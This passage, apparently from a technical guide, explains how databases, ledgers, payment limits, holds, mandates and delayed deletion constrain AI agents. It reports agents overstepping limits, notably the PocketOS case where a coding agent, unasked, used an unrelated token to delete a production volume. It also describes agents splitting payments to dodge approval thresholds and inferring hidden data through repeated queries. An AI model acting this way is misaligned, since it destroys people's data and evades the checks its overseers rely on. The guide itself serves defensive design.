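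The rules depend on how a query uses a column. A public column can appear anywhere in a query, while a hidden column can't appear at all. A query can use a condition-only column to select or match rows but can't return it in the result. An aggregate-only column can appear only inside a count, sum or average. If salary is aggregate-only, the model can write a query that returns the average salary but not one that lists individual salaries.

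Miyamoto and colleagues tested this on 1,034 Spider questions, using column rules assigned by a program. When they only described the rules in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, broke them in 30.7% of its outputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 20.4%. With PCC-SQL, Qwen broke none, and 88.7% of its outputs were compliant queries that ran without an error, up from 50.1%.

A query that complies and runs may still return the wrong result. Among questions that had a permitted direct answer, PCC-SQL with the larger Qwen model returned the correct result for 48.2% in Spider and 18.2% in BIRD.

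PCC-SQL's guarantee covers only a basic part of SQL and one query at a time. The system also needs access to the model's internal scores, so the platform couldn't use it with a commercial model that returns only text. The restriction applies only to queries written through PCC-SQL, so an agent that can reach the database through a shell command can send any query, and only the database's own grants and policies limit what that query can do.

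An aggregate can also reveal a single person's data. If only one employee works in the Leeds office, the average salary in Leeds is that person's salary. A rule that allows only aggregate queries would permit this one, so preventing the disclosure would take a further rule, such as a minimum number of people in each average.

### Roles that policies do not restrict

PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from that table's policies. If the platform's agents log in under the role that created the orders table, each will see all five orders, even though the policy is correct. This mistake is easy to make in a small project, where one role may both set up the tables and run the application.

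A table's owner can make the policies apply to its own queries with `ALTER TABLE … FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. This protects against careless queries but not against an agent that holds the owner's login, because that agent can disable row-level security. The rule would then fail the first test of independence. Agents should therefore use roles that own none of the tables they read.

Superusers, who administer the whole database, and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the policies. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies* shows the same exemptions in the manual for the newer version 17.1. According to CedarDB, its BYPASSRLS roles are exempt even from forced policies on tables they own.

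Some programs need to see every row, such as a nightly job that calculates the platform's total sales. The platform might give that job a service key, a credential for a program instead of a person, and attach it to a role exempt from row-level security. An agent that can read the key can access every shop's orders, so the platform should run the job on a separate machine and let the agent read only the finished total.

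A security-definer function can also reach data that its caller can't, because it runs with its owner's rights, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. Suppose a developer writes one to look up an order's delivery status by order number, but it returns the whole order. If the function's owner is exempt from the policy, shop 17's agent can call it with order number 103 and get shop 42's £300 order. Such functions should return only what the caller needs and check the caller's shop themselves.

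Policies also don't apply to some operations on whole tables, such as TRUNCATE, which empties a table. The agents in the example have no grant for it, but a developer who grants "all" rights to save time would let either agent remove both shops' orders at once, despite the policy.

### Missing and overly broad policies

A policy has no effect until the owner enables row-level security on the table. PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* describes this as a separate step, so a developer can write a sensible policy and still leave the table unprotected. The same happens when someone disables row-level security to investigate a fault. PostgreSQL keeps the policies but ignores them, so every role with a grant on the table can see all the rows.

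Data can also lose its protection when it is copied into a new table, because the original table's policy doesn't carry over. Suppose a platform employee asks an agent with broad rights to copy recent rows from `orders` into a new table, `monthly_report`. If the agent then grants both shops access so that their managers can read the report, each can read the other's sales. The platform could forbid agents to create tables in the main database, or regularly check for tables without row-level security.

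A policy in force can also allow too much. The condition `USING (true)` passes every row. This suits some tables, such as a public list of products, and PostgreSQL's documentation uses it in an example where everyone may read the user list but change only their own entries. On `orders`, it would open all five rows to anyone with a grant. Even if added temporarily for debugging, it would override `own_orders`, because a row needs to satisfy only one permissive policy.

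Reviewers need to check all the policies on a table together, along with its grants, its owner and whether row-level security is on. Testing under real roles also helps. PostgreSQL's manual recommends it and gives an example that switches to Alice's role and attempts forbidden changes. For the platform, one test could log in as `shop_17` and check that it sees exactly three orders. A second could try to add an order for shop 42 and check that this causes an error. These tests should run whenever someone changes the database's structure, including when an agent proposes the change.

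### When rights change during a query

The condition in `own_orders` uses only values in the row and the name of the role. The PostgreSQL documentation recommends this simple form where possible. A condition that looks up rights in another table can briefly apply outdated rights.

The manual gives an example with three levels of secrecy. A policy looks up each user's level in a table of users and lets them read information up to that level. Mallory has level 2. Alice, the administrator, wants to put a new secret in a level 2 row and keep it from Mallory. She lowers Mallory to level 1 and replaces the text in the row in one transaction, a group of changes that take effect together.

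Mallory can still read the secret if she started a query just before Alice's changes took effect and the query tries to lock the row for an update. The query waits for Alice to finish and then fetches the new text, but it tests the policy against the level Mallory had when the query began. That level was 2, which is high enough to read the row.

The window is short, but an agent that sends many queries at once may hit it more often than a person would. If rights rarely change, the administrator can lock the rights table while updating it, so that no query can use the old values. The administrator can also lower Mallory's level first, wait for all running transactions to end, and only then save the secret.

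This matters most when the platform removes someone's access because of an incident. Staff should stop the agent's running queries before adding anything the agent must not read.

### Inferring hidden data

An agent can learn about rows it can't read. Databases use constraints to keep data consistent, for example by rejecting duplicates, and a constraint has to cover every row to work. PostgreSQL therefore lets constraint checks bypass row-level security, and its documentation warns designers that these checks can leak information.

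Suppose each email address in the platform's customer table must be unique. Shop 42's agent tries to add a customer named Jo. The policy allows the new row because it belongs to shop 42, but the database reports a duplicate. The agent can't see any customer with Jo's address, so it can infer that Jo is a customer of another shop. It might tell the manager this without recognising it as a disclosure. Requiring addresses to be unique only within each shop would prevent this leak.

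References between tables can leak information in a similar way. If every refund must name an existing order, the database accepts a refund for order 104, which exists, and rejects one for order 999, which doesn't. Shop 42's agent can't read shop 17's orders, but it could find out which order numbers exist by trying them. Successful attempts would also leave refunds attached to another shop's orders. The platform can prevent both problems by requiring the refund and the order to belong to the same shop.

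A role can work out forbidden data from data it is allowed to read. Fei and colleagues give the example of a role that can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply them to get the salaries. No query reads the forbidden column, so their benchmark wouldn't count this as a violation, and ordinary grants wouldn't stop it.

A column that the agent can use only as a filter also reveals its contents over several queries. Suppose an agent can't display salaries but can ask which employees earn more than £50,000. It can then ask about £25,000 or £75,000, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten questions narrow a salary between £0 and £100,000 to a range of about £100, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each query obeys the rule that the column may be used only as a filter. The guarantee given by Miyamoto and colleagues doesn't cover attacks that combine several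 queries.

People could always do this, but it took patience and some knowledge of SQL. An agent can send ten queries in seconds, and may do so just because a user asked for an estimate. The platform could limit how many queries an agent may send, but a limit low enough to stop ten queries would also block much of the agent's ordinary work. For a value as sensitive as a salary, it is safer to withhold the column entirely, so that queries can't filter on it either.

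### After a permitted read

Row-level security doesn't control what an agent does with data after the database returns it. For example, it can't stop an agent from saving customers' addresses in a public code repository, because that action doesn't go through the database.

The model's working memory can also carry data from one shop to another. Suppose the platform uses one agent for both shops and switches the database role correctly before every query. The agent calculates shop 17's total of £125. Later in the same conversation, shop 42's manager asks how competitors are doing. The agent can answer from the earlier text without querying the database, so row-level security can't block the disclosure. The platform has to separate each shop's conversations and stored memory as strictly as it separates their rows.

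If shop 17 dismisses a manager and the platform removes the manager's role, the next query fails, but earlier answers remain in chat histories, reports and log files. Each copy needs its own access rules and a deletion date.

The platform can reduce how much data leaves the database. An agent that reports sales needs order amounts and dates, not names and addresses, so its role should have grants for only the amount and date columns. For an agent that reports only monthly totals, the platform could calculate the totals and give the agent no access to individual orders.

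## Ledger entries, holds and spending limits

The refund agent needs little data, but it also has to move money. The ledger that records each refund can apply its own rules, most of which build on double-entry bookkeeping.

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts. Each change is a debit or a credit, and the debits in a transaction must equal the credits, so total debits equal total credits across the whole ledger. A debit raises the balance of an account that records one of the shop's costs, such as refunds, and lowers the balance of an account that records what the shop owes somebody, such as a customer's store credit.

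If a faulty program credits a customer without debiting another account, the two sides don't match and the ledger should reject the entry. In TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, no program can write such an entry because each transfer has one account to debit, one to credit and a single amount.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose Asha reports a cracked kettle on the same morning that Ben complains about a late parcel. The agent confuses them and gives Ben £40 of store credit. Dana from customer support notices and posts two more entries.

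| Entry | Debit | Credit | Cost of refunds | Owed to Ben | Owed to Asha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refund | Refunds, £40 | Ben, £40 | £40 | £40 | £0 |
| Reversing entry | Ben, £40 | Refunds, £40 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Correct refund | Refunds, £40 | Asha, £40 | £40 | £0 | £40 |

Total debits and credits are both £120 at the end, but they also matched after the mistaken refund, when both were £40. The rule prevents money from appearing or vanishing in the books, but it can't detect that the money went to the wrong person.

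Dana could have reached the same final balances by changing "Ben" to "Asha" in the original entry. But Ben may already have seen his £40, and any report printed in the meantime would no longer match the ledger. The edit would also hide the agent's mistake, so the shop couldn't count how often it happens. Accounting ledgers therefore usually allow only new entries. An agent under that restriction can't erase its errors, whether to conceal them or to tidy up. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, a report from a firm that tests databases, notes that the values TigerBeetle stores are immutable, with limited exceptions.

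A reversing entry is a compensating transaction, and it can come too late. If Ben has already spent £30 of his £40 credit, reversing the full amount would leave him owing the shop £30. The ledger can allow that debt, refuse the entry or delay it. *Pending transfer reversals*, from the payment company Stripe, describes the last option for platforms that pass money on to other businesses' accounts. Stripe holds funds in the business's account and completes the reversal once the available balance and the held funds together cover it. The platform can cancel a pending reversal, for example if it requested the reversal by mistake.

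### Checks before money moves

A balance condition is the simplest check. TigerBeetle can require that an account's debits never exceed its credits. If the shop puts £1,000 into a separate account for refunds and sets this condition, the agent can't pay out more than £1,000 until somebody adds money.

The ledger or payment provider can also check who gets the money. It might refund only the card that paid for the order, or pay only suppliers on a list. It can cap each payment and the total over a day or a month, and require a second person's approval above a threshold. This separation of duties works only if the agent can't give the approval itself.

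An agent can easily defeat a limit on single payments, even without intending to. Suppose the agent also pays suppliers, and any payment above £200 needs a manager's approval. A packaging company mistakenly sends an invoice for £1,800 instead of £180. The provider rejects the payment, so the agent makes nine payments of £200. Each is within the limit, so no manager sees any of them.

If each payment is limited to L, n payments can move up to nL, and n is unrestricted. Adding a cumulative limit C caps the total at the smaller of nL and C. With a limit of £500 a week, the provider accepts two payments of £200 and refuses the third. The agent could still send another £100, so the shop overpays by at most £320 instead of £1,620. The approval threshold should also use a running total, so that a manager must approve any payment that takes a supplier's total for the week above £200.

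If a weekly £500 limit resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can send £500 just before the reset and another £500 just after. Checking each payment against the total for the last seven days prevents this.

Dakota, a payment provider, lets agents' owners set a cap for each payee and a cap across all payees. According to its documentation, a program that reads only the payee caps would schedule payments that exceed the overall cap. Dakota also counts scheduled payments toward the caps for the period in which they fall due, even before they are sent. Otherwise an agent could schedule ten payments against the same £500, because each would fit within the cap when it was scheduled.

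A list of allowed payees doesn't limit total spending by itself. If each of five suppliers has its own limit of £200 a month, the agent can spend £1,000 a month. Adding a sixth with the same limit raises this to £1,200, even though no existing limit has changed. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new one starts with an unused budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

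### Reserving money before paying it

A hold divides a payment into two steps. The ledger first reserves an amount so that no other payment can use it, and later takes the money or releases it. Hotels place a hold on a guest's card at check-in.

TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers* calls the reservation a pending transfer. A program can then resolve it once, either by posting it, which moves the money, or by voiding it, which releases the money. The hold can have a time limit, after which it expires and the full amount returns to the account. Because the ledger sets the amount aside at the start, neither posting nor voiding can break the account's balance condition.

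Suppose the shop's refund account contains £100. The agent reserves £40 for Asha's kettle and asks Dana to look at the photograph. Dana sees that only the lid has cracked and agrees to a £25 refund.

| Step | Held | Paid | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £0 | £0 | £100 |
| The agent reserves £40 | £40 | £0 | £60 |
| Dana posts £25 | £0 | £25 | £75 |
| Or Dana voids the hold | £0 | £0 | £100 |
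| Or the hold expires | £0 | £0 | £100 |

While the hold is in place, the ledger rejects a £70 refund to someone else because only £60 is available. According to TigerBeetle's *August in TigerLand* (2024), a program can post any amount up to the amount reserved. Rust Digger's *Two phase transfers*, a copy of TigerBeetle's documentation, gives an example of a hold of 123 followed by a payment of 100. The account's pending total falls by the full 123, so the remaining 23 is available again.

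Holds are useful for agents mainly because they allow time for review between reserving money and posting it. The shop could let the agent reserve money but let only Dana post it. If she does nothing, the hold expires and no money moves. If the agent can do both, it can post the £40 immediately after reserving it, before anyone reviews the payment.

An agent can mishandle a hold if it misunderstands what zero means in a request. According to *Two-phase transfers*, in the documentation for the open-source payment system Rafiki, a withdrawal has two phases if the request sets a timeout above zero, and zero means no timeout. An agent that leaves the timeout at zero might therefore skip the hold it meant to create. TigerBeetle once treated an amount of zero as an instruction to post the whole hold, but since version 0.16.0 zero can be a real amount. A model that learned from older documentation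 could easily send the wrong request.

### A refund whose reply is lost

Suppose Asha paid £120 for three kettles and one arrived cracked. The agent sends a £40 refund and the ledger posts it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent gets only a timeout error, so it tries again.

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the ledger recognise a repeated request. The ledger stores the key with the result of the first request. When the same key arrives again, the ledger returns that result and doesn't move any more money.

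| Second request | What the ledger does | Total paid to Asha |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Posts another refund | £80 |
| The same key | Returns the first result | £40 |
| A new key | Posts another refund | £80 |

A retry with a new key looks like a new refund. This can happen if the refund tool creates a random key for every call, or if the agent restarts and loses the old key. If Asha had bought only one kettle, a rule against refunding more than she paid would have blocked the second £40 regardless of the key. But she bought three, so £80 in refunds is plausible and the rule would allow it.

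The runtime, not the model, should therefore create the key and save it before sending the request. The key should identify the complaint, because a key made from the order number and amount would also block a legitimate refund if a second kettle cracked. HexDocs' *Handling Pending Transactions*, the manual of a bookkeeping library, shows one way to name keys. A hold has the key "order-123", the request that posts it has "order-123-post", and the one that cancels it has "order-123-void". The program can rebuild each key after a crash instead of creating a new one.

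An agent can also misread a reply. *Lifecycle & idempotency*, from Tesouro, another payment provider, recommends idempotency keys for retrying requests safely. Tesouro marks an accepted transfer as pending until it receives confirmation from further along the payment chain. If an agent takes "pending" to mean that the transfer failed and sends it again under a new key, the money may move twice.

When a payment times out, a program can check what happened to it instead of repeating it. CBA's *Timeout processes* describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's payment service does this. The service queues each timed-out payment and starts checking its status within seconds. If the payment went through, the service sends a request to void it. It repeats this process until the retries run out, the settlement date passes, or it confirms that the payment was declined or voided. In the first two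 cases, nobody may yet know whether the money moved.

### Recording what a customer authorised

If a customer's agent pays by card, the shop and the card issuer need to know what the customer authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

Suppose Asha asks her agent to buy a new kettle for at most £45 while she is at work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

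1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate limits the items and shops, and the payment mandate limits the amount and payee.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model, shows Asha both mandates. She signs them, and they include a key that ties them to her agent.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact checkout.
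5. Asha's credential provider, such as her digital wallet, compares the payment mandate with her limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop compares the basket with her checkout mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token is for this purchase.

If Asha is present, she can approve the final basket herself and sign the closed mandates. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop or credential provider can also bring her back to approve a purchase if it can't resolve one of her limits.

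The specification treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires all these checks to run in ordinary code. If the agent picks a £60 kettle, the credential provider has to refuse the token. This enforces the spending limit, provided the companies involved follow the specification.

AP2 makes the agent responsible for preventing a second purchase under the same authorisation. The agent must not present another open mandate until it gets a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. If it mistakes a lost reply for a refusal, it might buy a kettle from each of two shops, and each shop would receive a valid mandate. A credential provider that has a record of the first purchase could refuse the second.

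AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set a total budget for an agent that pays several times, but somebody has to keep the running total, and a shop that sees only its own sales can't. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, says that such budgets may need a shared record that different companies can consult. In September 2026 it published a draft for "Intent Services", which would let companies register a customer's instructions, look them up and update them.

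The table separates the limits that someone can enforce from the mandates' use as evidence.

| Question | Who can answer it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Are these items and this shop allowed? | Shop | Refuses the checkout |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Credential provider and card network | Refuse the payment token |
| Has the agent already used this authorisation? | The agent, under AP2's rule | Relies on the agent |
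| Has the agent exceeded a budget across shops? | Whoever keeps the shared total | Can refuse a payment if the total is complete |
| What did the customer sign? | Anyone with the mandates and receipts | Evidence in a dispute |

According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, Verifiable Intent links a customer's identity and instructions to the agent's action in a tamper-resistant record that customers, shops and card issuers can consult. Verifiable Intent can also help a shop decide whether to ask for further confirmation before completing a sale.

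If Asha disputes the purchase of a red kettle, the records can show that she signed a mandate allowing any colour, but not that she meant to allow it. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign instead of the customer. The signature then shows only that the provider claims she agreed, which seems weaker evidence if her dispute is with the provider's agent. AP2's specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes or how long to keep the records.

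These schemes were still unfinished in autumn 2026. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 version 0.2 is a pre-release. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, took over AP2's development. The alliance also received Verifiable Intent, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

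EMVCo has considerable influence because six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own it. But Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that EMVCo's draft created no new requirements for subscription businesses, and comments closed only on 30 September. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a technical consultation that nobody has to follow yet. On 2 October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still called Intent Services a proposal.

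EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and to mark payments as made by an agent. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International began their own work on identifying agents. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026) reports that each network will keep its own risk controls, so a network could recognise an agent and still refuse its payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a shop may have to check several kinds of mandate.

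### A budget shared by several agents

A running total is hardest to keep when several agents spend from the same budget and some replies get lost. Suppose a manager allows £80 for two refunds, and the refund agent gives £40 each to two helper agents, A and B. B pays its refund. A sends its refund request to an outside payment provider, but the reply never arrives. The refund agent assumes that A has failed and returns A's £40 to the budget. B then uses that money to refund a third customer. When the provider later completes A's request, the shop has paid £120 from a budget of £80.

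*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses this sequence. Every division of the budget added up, because A and B never had more than £80 between them. Idempotency keys wouldn't have helped either, because they only stop the same payment from happening twice, and the three refunds were different payments with different keys.

Their design gives each unit of the budget exactly one owner and one status at a time, so that

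available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money in transit is moving from one agent's budget to another's. Reserved money belongs to a payment that hasn't been sent. Quarantined money belongs to a payment that may have been sent but whose result is unknown. Committed money has paid for something, and forfeited money is permanently unusable because nobody could establish what happened.

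After A's timeout, B's £40 is committed and A's £40 is quarantined, so nothing is available. B's request for a second refund fails, and the total can't exceed £80 even if A's payment completes a week later.

This depends on the order of the steps. A trusted store outside the model first saves the reservation. In a single operation, it then changes the status to quarantined and signs a permit for the payment. The request can leave only after that. A gateway rejects any new payment without a valid permit. If the computer crashes while the money is still reserved, the saved record proves that no request left, so the store can return the money. After a later crash, the store must treat the payment as possibly made.

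Zhu and Wang explain why waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. However long the timeout is, when it ends the refund agent can't tell whether the payment never happened or happened but the reply is late. Returning the £40 is safe in the first case but causes overspending in the second.

The store therefore needs evidence from the receiver before it changes the quarantined amount. When it gets a signed receipt for a completed payment, it commits the amount charged and returns any remainder. It releases all £40 only if the receiver certifies that it never accepted the request and has permanently blocked it. A block alone isn't enough, because a request accepted earlier could still complete. If neither kind of evidence arrives, an administrator can mark the £40 as forfeited, but nobody can spend it again.

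TigerBeetle can safely return money when a hold expires because it controls both the hold and the payment. Once a hold has expired, nobody can post it, so a late request can't take the money. A shop's ledger doesn't control a payment at an outside provider. If the ledger's hold for that payment expired, it would return money that the provider may already have paid.

Helpers can also overspend when they lose contact with each other. If A and B both believe that the same £40 remains unallocated, each may spend it. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can let both helpers spend the same unit while disconnected and still guarantee the limit. The shop has to divide the money beforehand, which may leave one helper without funds while the other's £40 goes unused.

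To test the design, Zhu and Wang searched every reachable state of a small model with two units of budget and two actors. The search covered 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they changed the rule to refund money after a timeout, the search quickly found a sequence that led to overspending.

They also built a prototype with separate databases for the budget and the gateway. In ten test cases, they killed running processes nine times, for example just after a payment took effect but before the reply arrived. A separately written checker found no violations in these cases, but detected the overspending when they added the timeout refund.

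These results support the logic of the design, but they don't show how it would perform in a shop. The tests used no language models or real payment providers, and the prototype didn't cover transfers of budget between separate stores. The guarantee also requires a receiver that recognises repeated requests, reports what happened to them and can block old ones. If a provider issues receipts but can't certify that a payment never happened, the £40 may remain locked forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the budget's records may be consistent with each other but not match the real spending.

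A faulty or malicious helper could also lock up its whole allowance by starting payments and leaving them unresolved, so Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each helper can reserve. As with other gateways, the guarantee fails if a helper can access a credential that lets it pay directly.

The manager can still authorise another £40 while A's payment is uncertain. In Zhu and Wang's design, the £40 is a separate budget with its own limit. If A's payment then completes, the shop pays £120 in total, but neither budget's records will show an overspend. To cap the total, a shop has to enforce a single limit where managers issue the budgets.

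## Delayed deletion and separate backups

Dana could correct the refund to the wrong customer because the ledger still held the original entry. A deletion is harder to reverse because it removes the data a correction would need. Someone can undo it only if the system has kept that data somewhere.

### Three kinds of undo

Suppose the shop asks its agent to remove 12 test orders from the database, and the agent deletes all 5,000 orders. Engineers might use "rollback" to mean any of three ways to recover them.

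The first is a rollback in the strict sense. Until a program commits a transaction, the database can discard the transaction's changes without other users ever seeing them. If the agent notices that it has deleted 5,000 rows instead of 12, it can send `ROLLBACK` and lose only the other changes in that transaction. But many database tools commit every statement automatically, so the deletion may already be final when the agent reads the row count.

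With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. This usually protects a whole data store, such as a database's disk, rather than individual rows. Restoring the data store brings back everything it held when it was deleted, but a shop that relies on it can't take orders until it is restored.

Restoring a backup loses any changes made after it was taken. If the shop made its last backup at 3 a.m. and the agent deleted the orders at 3 p.m., the shop loses 12 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss by also saving a log of every change. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, describes a version that can rebuild a database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. It puts the result in a new database next to the old one, so staff can copy back the missing rows and keep newer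 ones.

| Method | Works until | Loss | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The transaction commits | Other changes in the same transaction | The program that made the change |
| Restoring within a waiting period | The period ends | Service while the data is offline | An account allowed to cancel the deletion |
| Restoring from a backup | The backup expires or someone deletes it | Changes since the backup | Whoever controls the backup |

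### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

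The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that two credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

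The agent then sent Railway's API one request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the volume that held the production data. The token was valid, so the API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. But the rules were in place and did not stop the request.

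Crane found no recent backup either. Railway's manual stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and he concluded that his had been deleted too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

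More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had written to say the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which describes the recovery as apparently complete. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Cooper helped restore the data within an hour. That hour seems to start when Cooper stepped in, since the whole recovery took days.

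Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine says PocketOS couldn't fully recover months of data, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first article but not his later update. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that by 30 April, Crane and Railway both said the data was back. They also agree on the token and the request. The claim that the recovery was complete is based on their statements.

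Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Railway also keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

### What the token allowed

Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access and that PocketOS's token had the broadest. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The table uses the descriptions in Railway's *Public API*.

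| Token | Where it works | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace, which can hold several projects | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project, such as staging | Only if someone created it for production |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approved for an outside app | Depends on the approved permissions |

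A project token for staging would have prevented this deletion, so Crane was wrong that Railway offered no narrower scope. But the first three levels limit where a token works, not which operations it permits. PocketOS needed a token that could only change production's domains, which none of those levels offers, so Crane's request for tokens limited by operation is still valid.

The token's place in an unrelated file also put everything it permitted within the agent's effective authority, however little the staging task required.

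### A waiting period on only one route

Railway already had a safeguard for this mistake. Its *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced in August that customers would have 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click. But this option applied only to deletions through the dashboard, while the API destroyed volumes immediately.

In a technical account of the dashboard's method, Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes these steps:

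1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
4. If someone cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

In the code Abdelwahab published, the function deletes the volume at once if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or lacks the name of the user or the record of the proposed change. Omitting one of these details therefore makes the deletion irreversible. PostgreSQL's row-level security has a safer default, since a forgotten policy hides rows instead of exposing them. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the PocketOS request passed through this function.

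On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) using the API to delete one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's staff therefore knew about the difference, but its manual documented only part of it. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command was permanent, but someone who had once restored a volume in the dashboard could easily expect the API to work the same way.

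The employee's public reply offered antjanlaban no recovery and didn't mention disaster backups. PocketOS got its data back after a post that, according to Leib, had more than 6.8 million views. The cases may differ in ways neither account describes, but a small company shouldn't count on getting its data back that way.

After the incident, Railway extended the same 48-hour delay to API deletions, as its *Changelog #0288* announced. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access. Crane had raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he could probably have restored the volume himself that afternoon if this delay had been in place.

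Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and issues short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent connected this way can't "go rogue". That holds at most for requests sent through the service, because an agent that finds an account token on disk can still call the API directly.

### What a waiting period has to withstand

Putting the delay on both the dashboard and the API still leaves other ways to destroy data. In May 2026, a customer who had replaced a database volume asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The customer was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the volume had been wiped instead. Railway's *Backups* page also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that needs an empty test database might well wipe the volume,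 and with the wrong identifier it would destroy data as `volumeDelete` did at PocketOS. The delay also doesn't cover a command inside the database that deletes every order. The shop needs point-in-time recovery or a backup to restore them.

The agent's credential also must not allow it to shorten the period. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) records that when a customer asked Railway to remove a volume sooner, its support bot replied that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff couldn't speed it up. This inconvenienced the customer, but it is the right rule for an agent that is sure the data is worthless. ScyllaDB, a database company, keeps backups for one day by default after a customer deletes a group of database servers, but the deletion request can set the period anywhere from 0 to 60 days. The default protects against an oversight, but an agent trying to clean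 up thoroughly could choose zero. A fixed minimum would leave time to recover the data if the agent was wrong to delete it.

Backups need the same protection. Railway's API has a command to delete a backup, so an agent told to cut storage costs could remove old backups weeks before anyone needed them.

A backup also has to be stored where the deletion it guards against won't remove it. Well before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny) for a way to keep backups when a volume is wiped, and another customer answered that it didn't seem possible. According to Railway's guide, only exported copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. But the guide's example creates the storage for these copies inside the same project, where an account token would presumably give access to them too. The shop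 would be safer storing its copies with another provider, using a key that can add files but not delete them.

Finally, someone has to notice in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and an email to an office address may sit unread until Monday. Damage that leaves the system running can take longer to find. Suppose an agent corrupts some order amounts on 1 March and Dana notices on 11 March. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, so every remaining daily backup contains the error. It keeps weekly backups for 27 days, but the newest clean one could date from 22 February. Restoring the whole database from it would lose 17 days of orders, so the shop should copy back only the damaged rows.

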